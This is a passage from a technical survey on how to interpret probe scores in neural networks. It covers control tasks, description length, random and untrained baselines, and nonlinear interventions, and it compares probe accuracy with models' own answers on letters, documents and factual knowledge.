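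selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a linear probe scores 95% on the real tags and 70% on the random ones, while an MLP scores 96% and 92%. Their selectivities are 25 and 4 points. The MLP's extra point on the real task means little, because the MLP can memorize almost any table of words and tags. Hewitt and Liang likewise found that linear probes and MLPs on ELMo were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the MLPs were far less selective.

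A probe with low selectivity could have memorized its answers, but may not have. Scoring it only on words absent from its training set tests this directly, because memorized answers don't help with new words. Selectivity also depends on the encoder. The control task is easier on a layer that clearly records each word's identity, so that layer can have lower selectivity than another even if both represent grammar equally well.

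A different control, shuffled labels, assigns a random label to every example, even when the same word occurs twice, so nothing the probe memorizes can help with new examples. If the held-out score is still high, either data leaked between the training and test sets or the scoring is too lenient. Nadaf's test of object colors failed this check because the scoring allowed ten guesses, which covered nearly all the common colors.

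### Description length

A probe's accuracy after training doesn't show how many examples it needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by imagining two people who both have the representations, only one of whom has the labels. The score is the number of bits that person must send so that the other can reconstruct every label.

In one version, the sender divides the n examples into blocks that end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n. The first block's labels cost log₂K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next block more cheaply. They retrain after every block. The total is

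L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | xⱼ),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, i runs from 1 to S − 1, and j runs over the examples in the next block.

Here is the cost for two encoders with 1,600 yes-or-no labels:

| Examples | Bits per label, encoder A | Bits per label, encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 401–800 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
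| 801–1,600 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 370 bits | 570 bits |

On the last block the two probes do equally well, so an ordinary test would show no difference between the encoders. But B's labels take 200 more bits to encode, because B's probe needed more examples to find the pattern. Labels with no pattern would take about 1,600 bits.

Voita and Titov's other version also counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, so a larger probe has to save enough bits elsewhere to make up for its size. They found description length more stable across probe settings than accuracy, and better at distinguishing real labels from random ones. But a short description shows only that the property is easy to learn from the vectors, not whether training the network made it easy.

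### Why random features can pass a linear probe

XOR, which defeated the linear probe on two coordinates, becomes easy after one fixed layer. Let x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Two such units are enough:

x₁x₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1.

If the coordinates agree, one of the units outputs 2 and the total is 1. If they differ, both units output 0 and the total is −1. A linear probe on this layer solves XOR perfectly, although the layer has learned nothing. Random weights can also work. There are only four possible inputs, so if a random layer has four linearly independent features on them, a linear probe can fit any labeling.

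*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026, preprint) applies the general form of this argument to probing. As the number of random features grows, the dot product of two inputs' features approaches a fixed similarity function, or kernel. If the property belongs to the space of functions associated with this kernel, a linear readout of enough random features can predict it with arbitrarily small error. The theorem doesn't establish whether the 768 features of a typical encoder are enough.

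Their simulation tests this with two factors, the coordinates of a random point in a square. A fixed set of 256 random cosine waves turns the factors into an input, which a two-layer network maps to a representation. Some networks kept their random weights, while others were trained to output the two factors through a linear layer, with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Forward R², the usual probe score, measures how well the factors can be predicted from the representation, and reverse R² measures how well the representation can be predicted from the factors.

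| Network with 1,024 features | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The random networks reached a forward R² near 1 with only about 100 features. In the network trained with weight decay, the two main directions accounted for 99.6% of the variance, and the square formed by the factors appeared in the representation as a flat sheet. The random network bent the same square into a saddle, and the linear probe did not detect this curvature.

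### Three measures beyond the probe score

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three measures to distinguish these cases. The first is reverse predictivity. If f(x) is the representation, z(x) the list of factors, and W and μ the best-fitting matrix and offset,

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖².

This is the share of the representation's variance that the factors account for linearly. Two factors can't account for all the variance of a representation that spreads over hundreds of directions, so there is a ceiling. With r independent factors, it is

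C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d),

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the representation's principal directions, from the largest to the smallest. The ratio R²_rev/C_r makes encoders easier to compare.

Spectral concentration asks whether the factors account for the largest directions:

SC = (1/r) · (R²₁ + … + R²_r),

where R²ᵢ is the share of variance along the i-th principal direction that is linear in the factors.

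The third measure is transfer. The researcher trains a probe under condition A, for instance one drawing style, and tests it under condition B. Kutluozen and colleagues score it on real encoders by the correlation between prediction and truth,

ρ = corr(w_A · f(x), z(x)) over inputs x from B,

where w_A holds the weights fitted under A.

For example, suppose a representation has ten uncorrelated directions. Two of them hold the two factors, each with variance 1, and the other eight hold unrelated content, each with variance 4. A linear probe reads the factors perfectly, so forward R² is 1. Reverse R² is 2/34, or 0.06, which is a quarter of the ceiling of 8/34, and SC is 0. If the factor directions instead have variance 4 and the others variance 1, the same linear probes are available, but reverse R² rises to its ceiling of 0.5 and SC rises to 1.

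A low reverse R² rules out the claim that the encoder organizes its vectors mainly around the chosen factors but, as the example also shows, it is not evidence that the probe supplied the answer. Reverse R² measures how much of the representation a property takes up, so an encoder that faithfully records a thousand properties will score low on most of them. Factors stored faithfully along a curve also score low, because all these measures are linear.

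### Pretrained vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues applied the measures to six pretrained vision transformers. They generated 10,000 scenes in each of two drawing styles, with four people and two animals whose twelve position coordinates served as the factors. These are the results for DINOv3-B/16, an encoder trained without labels, and for the same architecture with random weights:

| Measure | Pretrained | Random weights |
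|---|---|---|
| Forward R², class token | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse R², class token | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of the ceiling, class token, one style | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Correlation within a style, average patch | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation across styles, average patch | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The forward gap depends heavily on how the probe is fitted. Both scores in the first row use ridge regression with the same fixed penalty, which suppresses the random network's low-variance features more strongly. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, the random network's forward R² doubled to 0.66. A researcher who tunes a probe for the trained encoder and reuses its settings for the baseline will make the encoder look better than it is.

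Kutluozen and colleagues call the contribution of pretraining style-invariant because the gap in correlation between the pretrained and random networks was about the same within a style (0.41) and across styles (0.42). That is a generous reading, since the pretrained encoder's correlation dropped from 0.91 to 0.65 when the style changed. Even after they rescaled the predictions using half of the target images, the transferred probes explained only 16% and 31% of the variance in the two directions of transfer, compared with 1% and 2% for the random network. Pretraining clearly helped, but the probes still lost much of their accuracy. In the simulation, wide random networks did nearly as well as trained ones on new data, so success on a transfer test doesn't prove that training organized the representation.

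Reverse predictivity gave some odd results on older datasets. On dSprites (simple shapes) and MPI3D-realistic (computer-rendered images of a robot arm), the pretrained encoder predicted the factors better than the random one but had a lower reverse R². The random encoder's variance on these datasets lay in only a few directions, which makes a high reverse R² easier to reach. Larger DINOv3 models had a higher forward R² but a lower reverse R². The factors accounted for no more than 53% of the ceiling in any pretrained model. Kutluozen and colleagues don't expect general-purpose encoders to do much better, because their training doesn't favor any particular list of factors.

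### Untrained encoders and raw inputs

A probe trained on the same architecture with random weights shows how much of a score comes from the architecture and the probe together. A probe trained on the raw input shows how much the probe can do alone. Both baselines matter more as the probe gets larger.

*Shared Is Not Enough* (Kakati, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports a case in which the untrained encoder beat every trained one. The encoders processed images of simulated particle showers, and the probe had to predict a number describing each shower's shape. Kakati trained small encoders without labels, using I-JEPA, SimCLR and BYOL. I-JEPA uses a small extra network, called the predictor, to predict the representations of hidden image regions, while SimCLR and BYOL train the encoder on pairs of views of the same showers. Scores are reductions in median error from the 0.665 obtained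 by always guessing the median.

| Input to the probe | Probe with 85,000 weights | Probe with 7,800 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image patches | 0.322 | not reported |
| Untrained encoder | 0.310 | 0.074 |
| I-JEPA, wide predictor | 0.233 | 0.154 |
| BYOL | 0.155 | 0.079 |
| SimCLR | 0.153 | 0.078 |
| I-JEPA, default predictor | 0.061 | 0.020 |

The large probe removed almost half of the error with no encoder at all, so its success on the untrained encoder came from the probe itself. Without the two baselines, a score of 0.233 would seem to come from I-JEPA's training. With the small probe, the best trained encoder scored about twice as high as the untrained one, although the untrained score was still rising when the fitting stopped. Training may have made part of the information easier to read, but Kakati can't tell whether the trained encoders lost another part or only made it harder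 to read.

How long the probe was trained also mattered. The large probe reached its best validation score within 5,400 steps on the trained encoders, but needed between 11,700 and 39,300 steps on the untrained ones. A researcher who stopped every probe early would have underestimated the untrained baseline.

Subtracting the baseline can give a more stable result than the raw score. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a decoder could reconstruct a small patch of a layer's input from the layer's output, and reported

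R²(pretrained layer) − R²(random layer).

In layers that compress their input, larger decoders kept raising the scores. But in 18 of 20 cases, the difference between the pretrained and random layers had the same sign with the largest decoder as with the linear one. The difference was sometimes negative, since some pretrained layers preserve less of their input than random layers do.

A random network differs from a trained one in many ways, so the subtraction doesn't show what training changed. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore copied one property of the trained weights at a time into a random layer. Copying the singular vectors, which are the directions the weights read from and write to, improved reconstruction in 11 of 13 models. Copying the singular values, which set how strongly the layer passes on each direction, tended to make it worse.

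### Interventions with unrestricted maps

A probe score can't show that a network uses a property, so researchers usually change the network's vectors and see how its output responds. This test can also be too permissive. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a common version, in which researchers try to match a network's internal states with the steps of an algorithm.

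One task gives the network four objects and asks whether "a equals b" and "c equals d" are both true or both false. The natural algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. To test whether the network does this, the researcher fits an invertible map φ that transforms a layer's vector so that one group of coordinates represents whether "a equals b" is true. The researcher then replaces the values of those coordinates with the values from another input, applies φ⁻¹ and runs the rest of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

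Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Two of these assumptions explain why. First, different inputs give different vectors, so φ can identify the input and compute the algorithm's steps by itself. Second, each possible output can be produced by some vector in the layer, so φ⁻¹ can return a vector that gives the output the algorithm requires. The map therefore computes the algorithm, and the network only has to carry the result to the output.

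In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, nonlinear maps reached more than 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. On language models with random weights, the maps reached 100% when the task was to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with the right name. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. The complexity of the map therefore carries information about the network, but the researchers see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

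An intervention is more convincing if the researcher chooses its direction without using the outputs that the intervention is meant to explain. Nanda and colleagues took the directions for their interventions on Othello-GPT from their linear probe, so the interventions could have failed to affect the network's later layers. If the researcher does fit a map to the outputs, an untrained network is again the baseline, and a map that works equally well on that network is not evidence about what training produced.

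### Cases where stronger probes still fail

Sometimes a stronger probe finds little more than a linear one. In *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026) tested whether frozen image encoders record the central pressure of tropical cyclones in infrared satellite pictures. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and they classed storms below 980 hectopascals as intense. Linear probes on every encoder made larger errors on intense storms than on moderate ones. The researchers then tried stronger probes on DINOv3, the best-performing encoder. The table gives errors in standard deviations of the pressure.

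| Model and readout | Error, moderate storms | Error, intense storms |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, two-layer MLP probe | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| DINOv3, small transformer probe | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| V-JEPA 2, a frozen video encoder | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-18 trained directly on the pictures | not reported | 0.40 |

Neither stronger probe removed the gap. The gap alone doesn't show that the encoder lost anything, because intense storms look more alike and their pressure is harder to judge from any picture. The last row is better evidence of a loss, because an ordinary image network trained from scratch on the pictures did better on intense storms than either probe on DINOv3. The pictures therefore contain information about pressure that these probes couldn't recover. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain this, since the main probing set had 53,200 pictures.

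The difference between 0.40 and 0.47 is modest, and only approximate because Yao and colleagues may not have used the same standard deviation for both. V-JEPA 2 did better still, though it received short clips, which contain more information than a single image. The evidence suggests that information about intensity is degraded in DINOv3's vectors, but doesn't show that it is absent. Yao and colleagues don't rule out that a nonlinear probe could do better.

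CLIP's text encoder gives a starker example. In the preprint *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) wrote captions of up to five sentences about a scene and changed one spatial relation, such as "on" to "beneath". They trained a probe to identify the relation in the original captions and tested whether it identified the new relation in the edited ones. Their input-only baseline was a bag of words, a count of each word in the caption. Guessing among the 16 relations gives 6% accuracy.

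| Input to the probe | Linear probe (points above guessing) | MLP probe (points above guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 35.9 | 21.8 |
| CLIP's summary token, layer 2 | 4.5 | 21.4 |
| CLIP's summary token, last layer | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| CLIP's vectors for the relation word itself, last layer | 93.3 | not reported |

The MLP added only 2 points at the last layer, which left CLIP far below a baseline that only counts words. The same MLP scored 21.4 points at layer 2, so a weak probe alone doesn't explain the failure at the last layer. The last row shows that the relation was still encoded at the position of the relation word, but it didn't reach the single vector that CLIP compares with images. Averaging all the token vectors instead didn't recover it.

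Two details limit the conclusion. The probes had only 1,196 training captions, and the MLP did worse than the linear probe on the bag of words, which suggests it overfit. The captions were also long to encode in a single vector. When Garg and Shani kept only the edited sentence, the linear probe's score on CLIP rose to 48.7 points, about half the bag-of-words score for the same sentences. This helps reconcile the result with the success of linear probes on CLIP's vectors for short captions about two objects.

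"Absent" also needs a qualification here, because CLIP's final text vector probably still differs between the two captions. Its text encoder processes text from left to right, like the language models in the injectivity proof of Nikolaou and colleagues. If so, some readout could distinguish the captions in principle. In practice, a linear probe and an MLP with this much training data can't, even though the answer is written in the input.

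### A procedure for interpreting probe scores

A researcher can combine these checks in the following order.

1. Choose the property and the score, and keep related examples out of the test set. Garg and Shani put all captions from one image on the same side of the split, and Yao and colleagues did the same with all pictures of one storm.
2. Widen the readout one step at a time: a standardized cosine, a linear probe, a product of two linear readouts, then an MLP or kernel probe. Try other layers, and an attentive probe on the unpooled vectors, before blaming the encoder.
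3. At every step, run the same readout on shuffled labels, on an untrained encoder and on the raw input. Tune the penalty and the length of training separately for each. If the same words or objects recur across examples, add a control task.
4. Repeat the fitting with different amounts of data, for example 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, or compute the description length.
5. Test the fitted probe on shifted data, such as a new style or new combinations of familiar objects.
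6. Change the network's vectors along the direction the probe has found and check whether the output changes as predicted.

The results then support different conclusions:

| Pattern of results | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The linear probe fails, a stronger probe succeeds, and all the baselines stay low | The encoder holds the property in a form that the linear probe can't read |
| The raw input scores as high as the encoder | The probe can do the task alone, so the score gives the encoder no credit |
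| The untrained encoder scores as high, but the raw input doesn't | The architecture's random features explain the score, and training need not have added anything |
| The trained encoder wins with a small probe or little data, and loses its lead with a large probe or more data | Training made the property easier to read but may not have preserved more information about it |
| The control task scores nearly as high as the real one | The probe may have memorized, and only a test on unseen words or objects can settle it |
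| The probe succeeds on familiar data and fails on shifted data | The readout doesn't generalize; a new probe fitted to the shifted data can show whether the vectors still hold the property |
| Every probe fails, and scores are still rising with more data | No conclusion about the encoder yet |
| Every probe fails, more data doesn't help, and a model trained on the raw input succeeds | The tested vectors have lost the property or hold it in a form that is unreadable in practice |
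| Every probe fails, and so does a model trained on the raw input | The input may not contain the property, so the failure says nothing about the encoder |
| The probe succeeds, and a simple intervention changes the output as predicted | The network uses the property, at least on the inputs tested |
| The probe succeeds, and the intervention has no effect | The property is decodable, but there is no evidence that the network uses it |

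Othello-GPT is one of the few cases that pass the tests for both decodability and use. The nonlinear probe did well only on the trained network, and the interventions changed the predicted moves. A linear probe later succeeded with the labels "mine" and "yours", which removed the worry that the nonlinear probe was strong enough to have learned the answer itself. A stronger probe's success is a reason to look for a simpler readout that works as well, because a simpler readout can learn less by itself.

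## When a probe finds more than the model answers

Researchers can score a complete model's own answer like any other readout and compare it with a probe on the same inputs:

gap = probe accuracy − answer accuracy.

Suppose a language model names the last letter of a word correctly 55% of the time, while a linear probe on its vectors is right 95% of the time. This 40-point gap may exist because the model could name the letter more often than it does, but a gap can also appear when the model has no unused ability.

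A probe can outscore the model's own answers partly because their chance levels differ. A model that writes freely may produce text that matches neither "yes" nor "no" and score 0%, while a probe that chooses between two equally common labels scores 50% by guessing. Giving the model the same two options removes this difference, but the model may still be biased towards one of them. Suppose its score for "yes" exceeds its score for "no" by 3 when the correct answer is yes and by 1 when it is no. The model then always answers "yes" and is right half the time. A probe that learns to answer "yes" only when the difference exceeds 2 is always right. The 50-point gap comes entirely from where the threshold is set, which a researcher could correct using only the model's output scores.

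The comparison also favors the probe, which is trained on hundreds or thousands of labeled examples, while the model receives an instruction and perhaps a few solved examples. Researchers often report the probe's results from the layer where it performs best.

### Letters in words

In the preprint *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what linear probes found and what the models answered in 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Each prompt contained three solved examples and a question about the letters of an English word. The probes learned from several hundred labeled examples and were scored on new words. To give the models the same options as the probes, such as the 26 letters, Acharya and colleagues counted the option with the highest output score as the model's answer.

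| Question | Gap in the three smallest models (points) | Gap in the three largest models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Last letter | 42.4 | 1.3 |
| Most frequent letter | 13.5 | 7.6 |
| Number of letters | 23.7 | 3.9 |
| Letter at a given position | 2.9 | −0.4 |
| Letter before a given letter | 7.8 | 14.0 |
| Occurrences of a given letter | 10.5 | 10.1 |
| Number of different letters | 13.9 | 14.8 |

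In the largest models, the last-letter probes score 99% to 100%, and the models' own answers are almost as accurate. A probe near 100% can't improve further, so the gap must shrink as the answers get better. The smaller gap is therefore not, by itself, evidence that larger models express more of what they encode.

Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches differences near 100%. A probe at 90% and an answer score of 50% differ by 40 points, or 2.2 on the logit scale. Scores of 99.8% and 98% differ by only 1.8 points, but by 2.3 on the logit scale. The correlation between model size and the last-letter gap weakened from −0.81 to −0.31 and was no longer significant. The researchers dropped the claim that the gap narrows, as they had decided in advance to do in that case. However, logit differences near 100% are less reliable,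 because with 800 examples a score in that range depends on a handful of errors. Still, the largest models name nearly all the last letters that the probe finds.

The other questions show no common trend. After correction for 21 tests, only the last-letter trend in raw points remains significant. A gap near zero doesn't rule out hidden information, because the probe and the model may both miss it.

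Part of a probe's score may not depend on the model. A classifier given only a word's length and its set of letters, without their order, correctly predicted the last letter 55% of the time, compared with 14.5% for always guessing the most common last letter. In the first version of the counting task, high counts tended to come from long words, and the probes beat a classifier that had no access to the model's vectors in only 2 of the 16 models. After Acharya and colleagues rebalanced the words, the probes beat it in 14. On the first version, a gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's could have been mistaken for a hidden ability to count.

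A probe at the end of the prompt may also find a word's stored spelling rather than an answer the model has worked out. To separate the two, Acharya and colleagues put the same words in a sentence with no question and probed the words' own tokens. These tokens encoded the last letter in every model, and about 70% of the signal beyond the word-only baseline was already in the vectors entering the first layer. Asking the question added a signal at the end of the prompt, mostly in the later half of the network, and this signal grew with model size. Probes recovered less information about the last letter from the end of the prompt than from the word itself in the smallest model, but more in Phi-4, one of the largest. Part of what a probe finds in a small model may therefore be a copy of the spelling that the later layers never turn into an answer.

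### Questions about documents

In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) found gaps in three models that take images and text as input. The models answered yes-or-no questions about the colors and shapes in simple pictures, the spelling of a printed word, the parts of a page and the values in a chart. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-32B before and after fine-tuning all its language-model layers on each task.

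| Task | Answers (%) | Probe (%) | Answers after fine-tuning (%) | Probe after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors and shapes | 68.0 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 96.6 |
| Printed words | 54.4 | 79.8 | 68.1 | 84.4 |
| Parts of a page | 66.5 | 92.9 | 83.4 | 92.9 |
| Charts | 63.3 | 70.5 | 66.5 | 72.2 |

The first gaps range from 7 to 26 points, but the probes had large advantages. Each learned from about 75,000 to 100,000 labeled examples, and the table shows the best layer's score.

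The choice of examples may also have widened the gaps. Kawasaki and colleagues kept only examples that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller model from the same family, answered incorrectly. This lowers the larger model's answer score if the two models share some mistakes, and it may also help the probe. If the smaller model answered the same yes-or-no questions, the correct label was always the opposite of its answer, so a probe could succeed by detecting the tempting wrong answer and reversing it. Training and testing a probe on unselected examples would show how much the selection affected the gaps.

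Fine-tuning improved the model's answers on parts of a page by 17 points while the probe's score stayed the same, which suggests that training mainly connected existing information to the output. This is weaker evidence of an existing ability than it seems, however, because the model made ten passes over the same large set of labels, which is enough training to teach a skill as well as to reveal one. On charts, the same fine-tuning added only 3 points.

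Kawasaki and colleagues report that fine-tuning only the middle layers works better than fine-tuning all layers. It did better on two of the four tasks and slightly worse on the other two. Fine-tuning the lower and middle layers in separate steps, using whichever order worked better for each task, beat fine-tuning all layers on all four.

### Hidden factual knowledge

Facts allow a cleaner test, because labels for some facts can't teach a probe unrelated ones. Learning who wrote one novel doesn't tell it who wrote another. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a score S ranks the possible answers to a question q:

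K = the share of pairs (a, b) for which S(q, a) > S(q, b),

where a is a correct answer and b a plausible wrong one. An external score uses only the probabilities that the model outputs, while an internal score may use its hidden vectors. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score. Both kinds of score rank the same candidates and only the order counts, so a misplaced yes-or-no threshold cannot create the gap.

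Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They generated 1,000 answers to each question, used another language model to grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The internal score came from a linear probe, trained on separate questions and applied to the model's vector for a question followed by a proposed answer. The external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

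One question asked which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B's generation probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, so K, the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, was 0.375. Using the model's probability of answering "True" when asked whether a candidate was correct raised K to 0.625, and the probe ranked all eight pairs correctly. But the probe gave even its top candidate, "Volvo Buses", only a 46.5% chance of being correct, so a 50% threshold would have rejected every candidate.

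The probe gave the highest average K for every model and question type. Its relative lead over the best external score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

The "True" prompt always gave the best external score. Some of the knowledge missing from the generation probabilities could therefore be recovered by asking the model a different question, without access to its vectors. Comparing the probe with the "True" score still favors the probe, because only the probe learned from labeled answers. A fairer comparison would be with a readout fitted to the three external scores using the same labels.

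For 7.2% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct and the model gave the database's answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. The probe might partly be detecting that the added answer came from a database, for example because it used a name's full official form. Adding wrong names from the same database would control for this.

Hidden knowledge in this sense is closer to recognition than to recall, because the probe starts from a vector for a proposed answer, which someone must first supply. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the model's own 1,000 answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Choosing the answer with the highest generation probability already gave 22.3%. When they added the correct answer to sets that lacked it, the probe's accuracy reached 32.0%.

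The size of the gap also did not predict how much the probe could improve a model's accuracy. Gemma had the largest gap in K, but its accuracy rose by only 1 point, compared with 3.3 points for Llama. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) had previously used a probe to choose among 30 generated answers. In both cases, the probe can only help choose among answers the model generates, so it can't help when none of them is correct.

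### Gaps during training

Information can become readable in a network before the network uses it in its answers. For example, *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) reports a stage in training when changing an image generator's internal vectors could produce combinations of concepts that ordinary prompts could not yet produce. The generators were small and the data synthetic, but this is stronger evidence than a probe's score because the generators produced the images themselves.

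A gap between a probe and a network's answers can also appear because the answers get worse. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained image classifiers on data with some labels replaced at random. The networks' accuracy on correctly labeled test images rose early in training, then fell as they memorized the wrong labels. Probes on the best layers usually lost less accuracy than the networks did.

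These probes learned from the same corrupted labels as the networks. For each label, one probe finds the main direction of the vectors of the images with that label. It then assigns a new image to the class whose direction best matches the image's vector. This can work even when most labels are wrong. With ten equally common classes and a 60% chance of replacing each label with a random one, 46% of the images labeled "cat" show cats, while each of the other nine classes makes up 6%, so the main direction can still reflect cats. The network, by contrast, must fit every wrong label to reach perfect training accuracy.

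Ketha and Ramaswamy then replaced the weights of the network's output layer with the probe's class directions and set the offsets to zero. The edited network makes exactly the same predictions as the probe on the last layer. In most cases its test accuracy improved without further training. The edit did not use the correct labels of the test images, so the improvement had to come from the network's vectors and the corrupted training data.

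ResNet-18 was the main exception. No probe on its later layers beat the network's own answers, and at lower noise levels the edit made the answers worse. A quadratic probe on the early layers clearly beat the network, but at high noise levels this probe did better on the untrained network than the network itself ever did during training. Its advantage at those levels is therefore not evidence that the network had learned an ability and then stopped expressing it.

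The timing is different in grokking, where a network fits its training examples perfectly but stays near chance on new ones, then improves abruptly much later. According to one account, the encoder barely changes until shortly before this improvement. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this by splitting each network into an encoder φ and a final linear layer W, giving the output Wφ(x) for an input x. The networks learned addition modulo 113, combinations of permutations, and the parity of three inputs hidden among 40.

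Chou and colleagues measured the encoder's progress by projecting its vectors onto random lower-dimensional subspaces. Their measure, the critical dimension, is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear readout can still separate the classes at least half the time. A lower value means the classes are easier to separate. Across the tasks, 20% to 80% of the total fall in critical dimension on training data, and 5% to 50% on test data, came before test accuracy began to rise. During this period, the updates to the final layer favored the training examples.

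The encoder was therefore improving before the answers did, but at the lower end of the range, 95% of the improvement on test data was still to come. The critical dimension measures how separable the vectors are when the correct labels are known, so a fall in it doesn't show that a readout fitted to the training examples could already solve new ones.

A more direct check is to fit a probe to the same examples the network was trained on. Chou and colleagues did this for a reported case of grokking on handwritten digits, in which the initial weights were unusually large and the training set had only 1,000 images. The probe's accuracy fell during the long delay before test accuracy rose, so the encoder was getting worse while the network's answers stayed poor. Both the delay and the decline disappeared under ordinary training conditions. A late jump in test accuracy can therefore occur after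 the representation has worsened, as well as after it has slowly improved.

In the preprint *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) looked inside small language models for answers they had not yet learned to give. The models apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation without more weights. Each question required them to follow a chain of relations through an artificial world and had 40 possible answers. Lam-Muir trained separate models on English-like sentences and on symbols, then probed them on questions they did not yet answer correctly.

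| Readout or baseline | Sentences (%) | Symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained model | 5.6 | 10.2 |
| Probe on an untrained model | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Baseline from answer frequencies | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Uniform guessing | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The vectors held some information about the future answer, but very little. With sentences, the probe beat the frequency baseline by only 0.8 points, and it was never right for 24 of the 40 answers. Vectors that helped rule out a few answers could produce such a score without representing the correct answer.

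Lam-Muir could not measure how this information developed over training. The probe covered only questions the model still got wrong, so each question dropped out once the model learned it. A rising or falling curve could therefore reflect a change in the questions rather than in the vectors.

Fast learning can also wrongly suggest that a model already had an ability. The model trained on sentences needed 13,055 epochs (passes through the training data) to master chains of three relations, then only 8 more to master chains of four. During the long stage, it never answered more than 3 of 40 questions about chains of four correctly. Lam-Muir points out that one can't tell from its answers alone whether the model already had the ability or learned it quickly at the end.

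### When a gap is evidence of a capability

A positive gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's shows that someone with labels can build a readout that is more accurate than the model's answers. The gap is evidence of the model's own capability if the model can then answer correctly after a change that does not itself supply the answers. Judging this requires knowing how much of each answer comes from the researcher.

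A correct answer to a different prompt can be the clearest evidence that the model has the capability, because changing the prompt leaves the weights alone, provided that the new wording contains no clue to the answer. A prompt that includes a proposed answer supports a narrower conclusion. If the model correctly outputs "True" for "Volvo Buses", this shows that it can recognize the manufacturer, but not that it can produce the name itself.

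Interventions also differ in whether they supply the answer. Adding a direction for "Paris" to the model's activations on a question about France's capital does supply it. If the output changes, later layers can use that direction, but the model may not have known the capital. Nadaf's function vector for capitals encoded the task but none of the answers, so the model's correct responses are much better evidence of a capability that ordinary prompts had not revealed.

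Fine-tuning is harder to interpret because it can teach the model the ability being tested. For facts, the researcher can train the model on some questions and test it on unrelated ones. Training on who wrote 50 novels can teach a model to answer in the right form, but not who wrote 50 others. Testing on new words does not rule out teaching in a letter task, because the model may learn a rule for finding the last letter from the training words. The researcher can check this by fine-tuning an untrained network or an earlier version of the model on the same few examples. If only the later version learns the task, fine-tuning probably brought out an ability the model already had or completed one it had partly learned.

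The same difference helps to answer a common objection to probes, that their labels have told them what to look for. Labels do two jobs. They select which property the probe should read, and they can teach the probe how to compute it. Selection takes little data. Suppose a vector stores 1,000 independent yes-or-no properties, each true half the time, and a probe must find the one that matches its labels. A wrong property agrees with n random examples by chance with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the expected number of wrong properties that still fit is

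999/2ⁿ.

After 10 examples, about one wrong property still fits, and after 20, the expected number is about 0.001. Real probes need more examples because they must find a direction among infinitely many instead of choosing from a list. But a probe that succeeds after a few dozen examples has probably selected something that was already easy to read from the model. If it needs 100,000, it may have learned much of the task itself, so control tasks and untrained encoders become essential.

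Even if a probe's training labels only select the right property, the model may be unable to select it from a prompt. A user who can only ask questions then can't use the information, though someone who can read the model's vectors and attach a trained readout can. Ketha and Ramaswamy's edited networks show that a developer can sometimes build such a readout into the model. Whether the model counts as having the capability therefore depends on who has access to it and what changes they can make.

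## Capability estimates under fixed evaluation protocols

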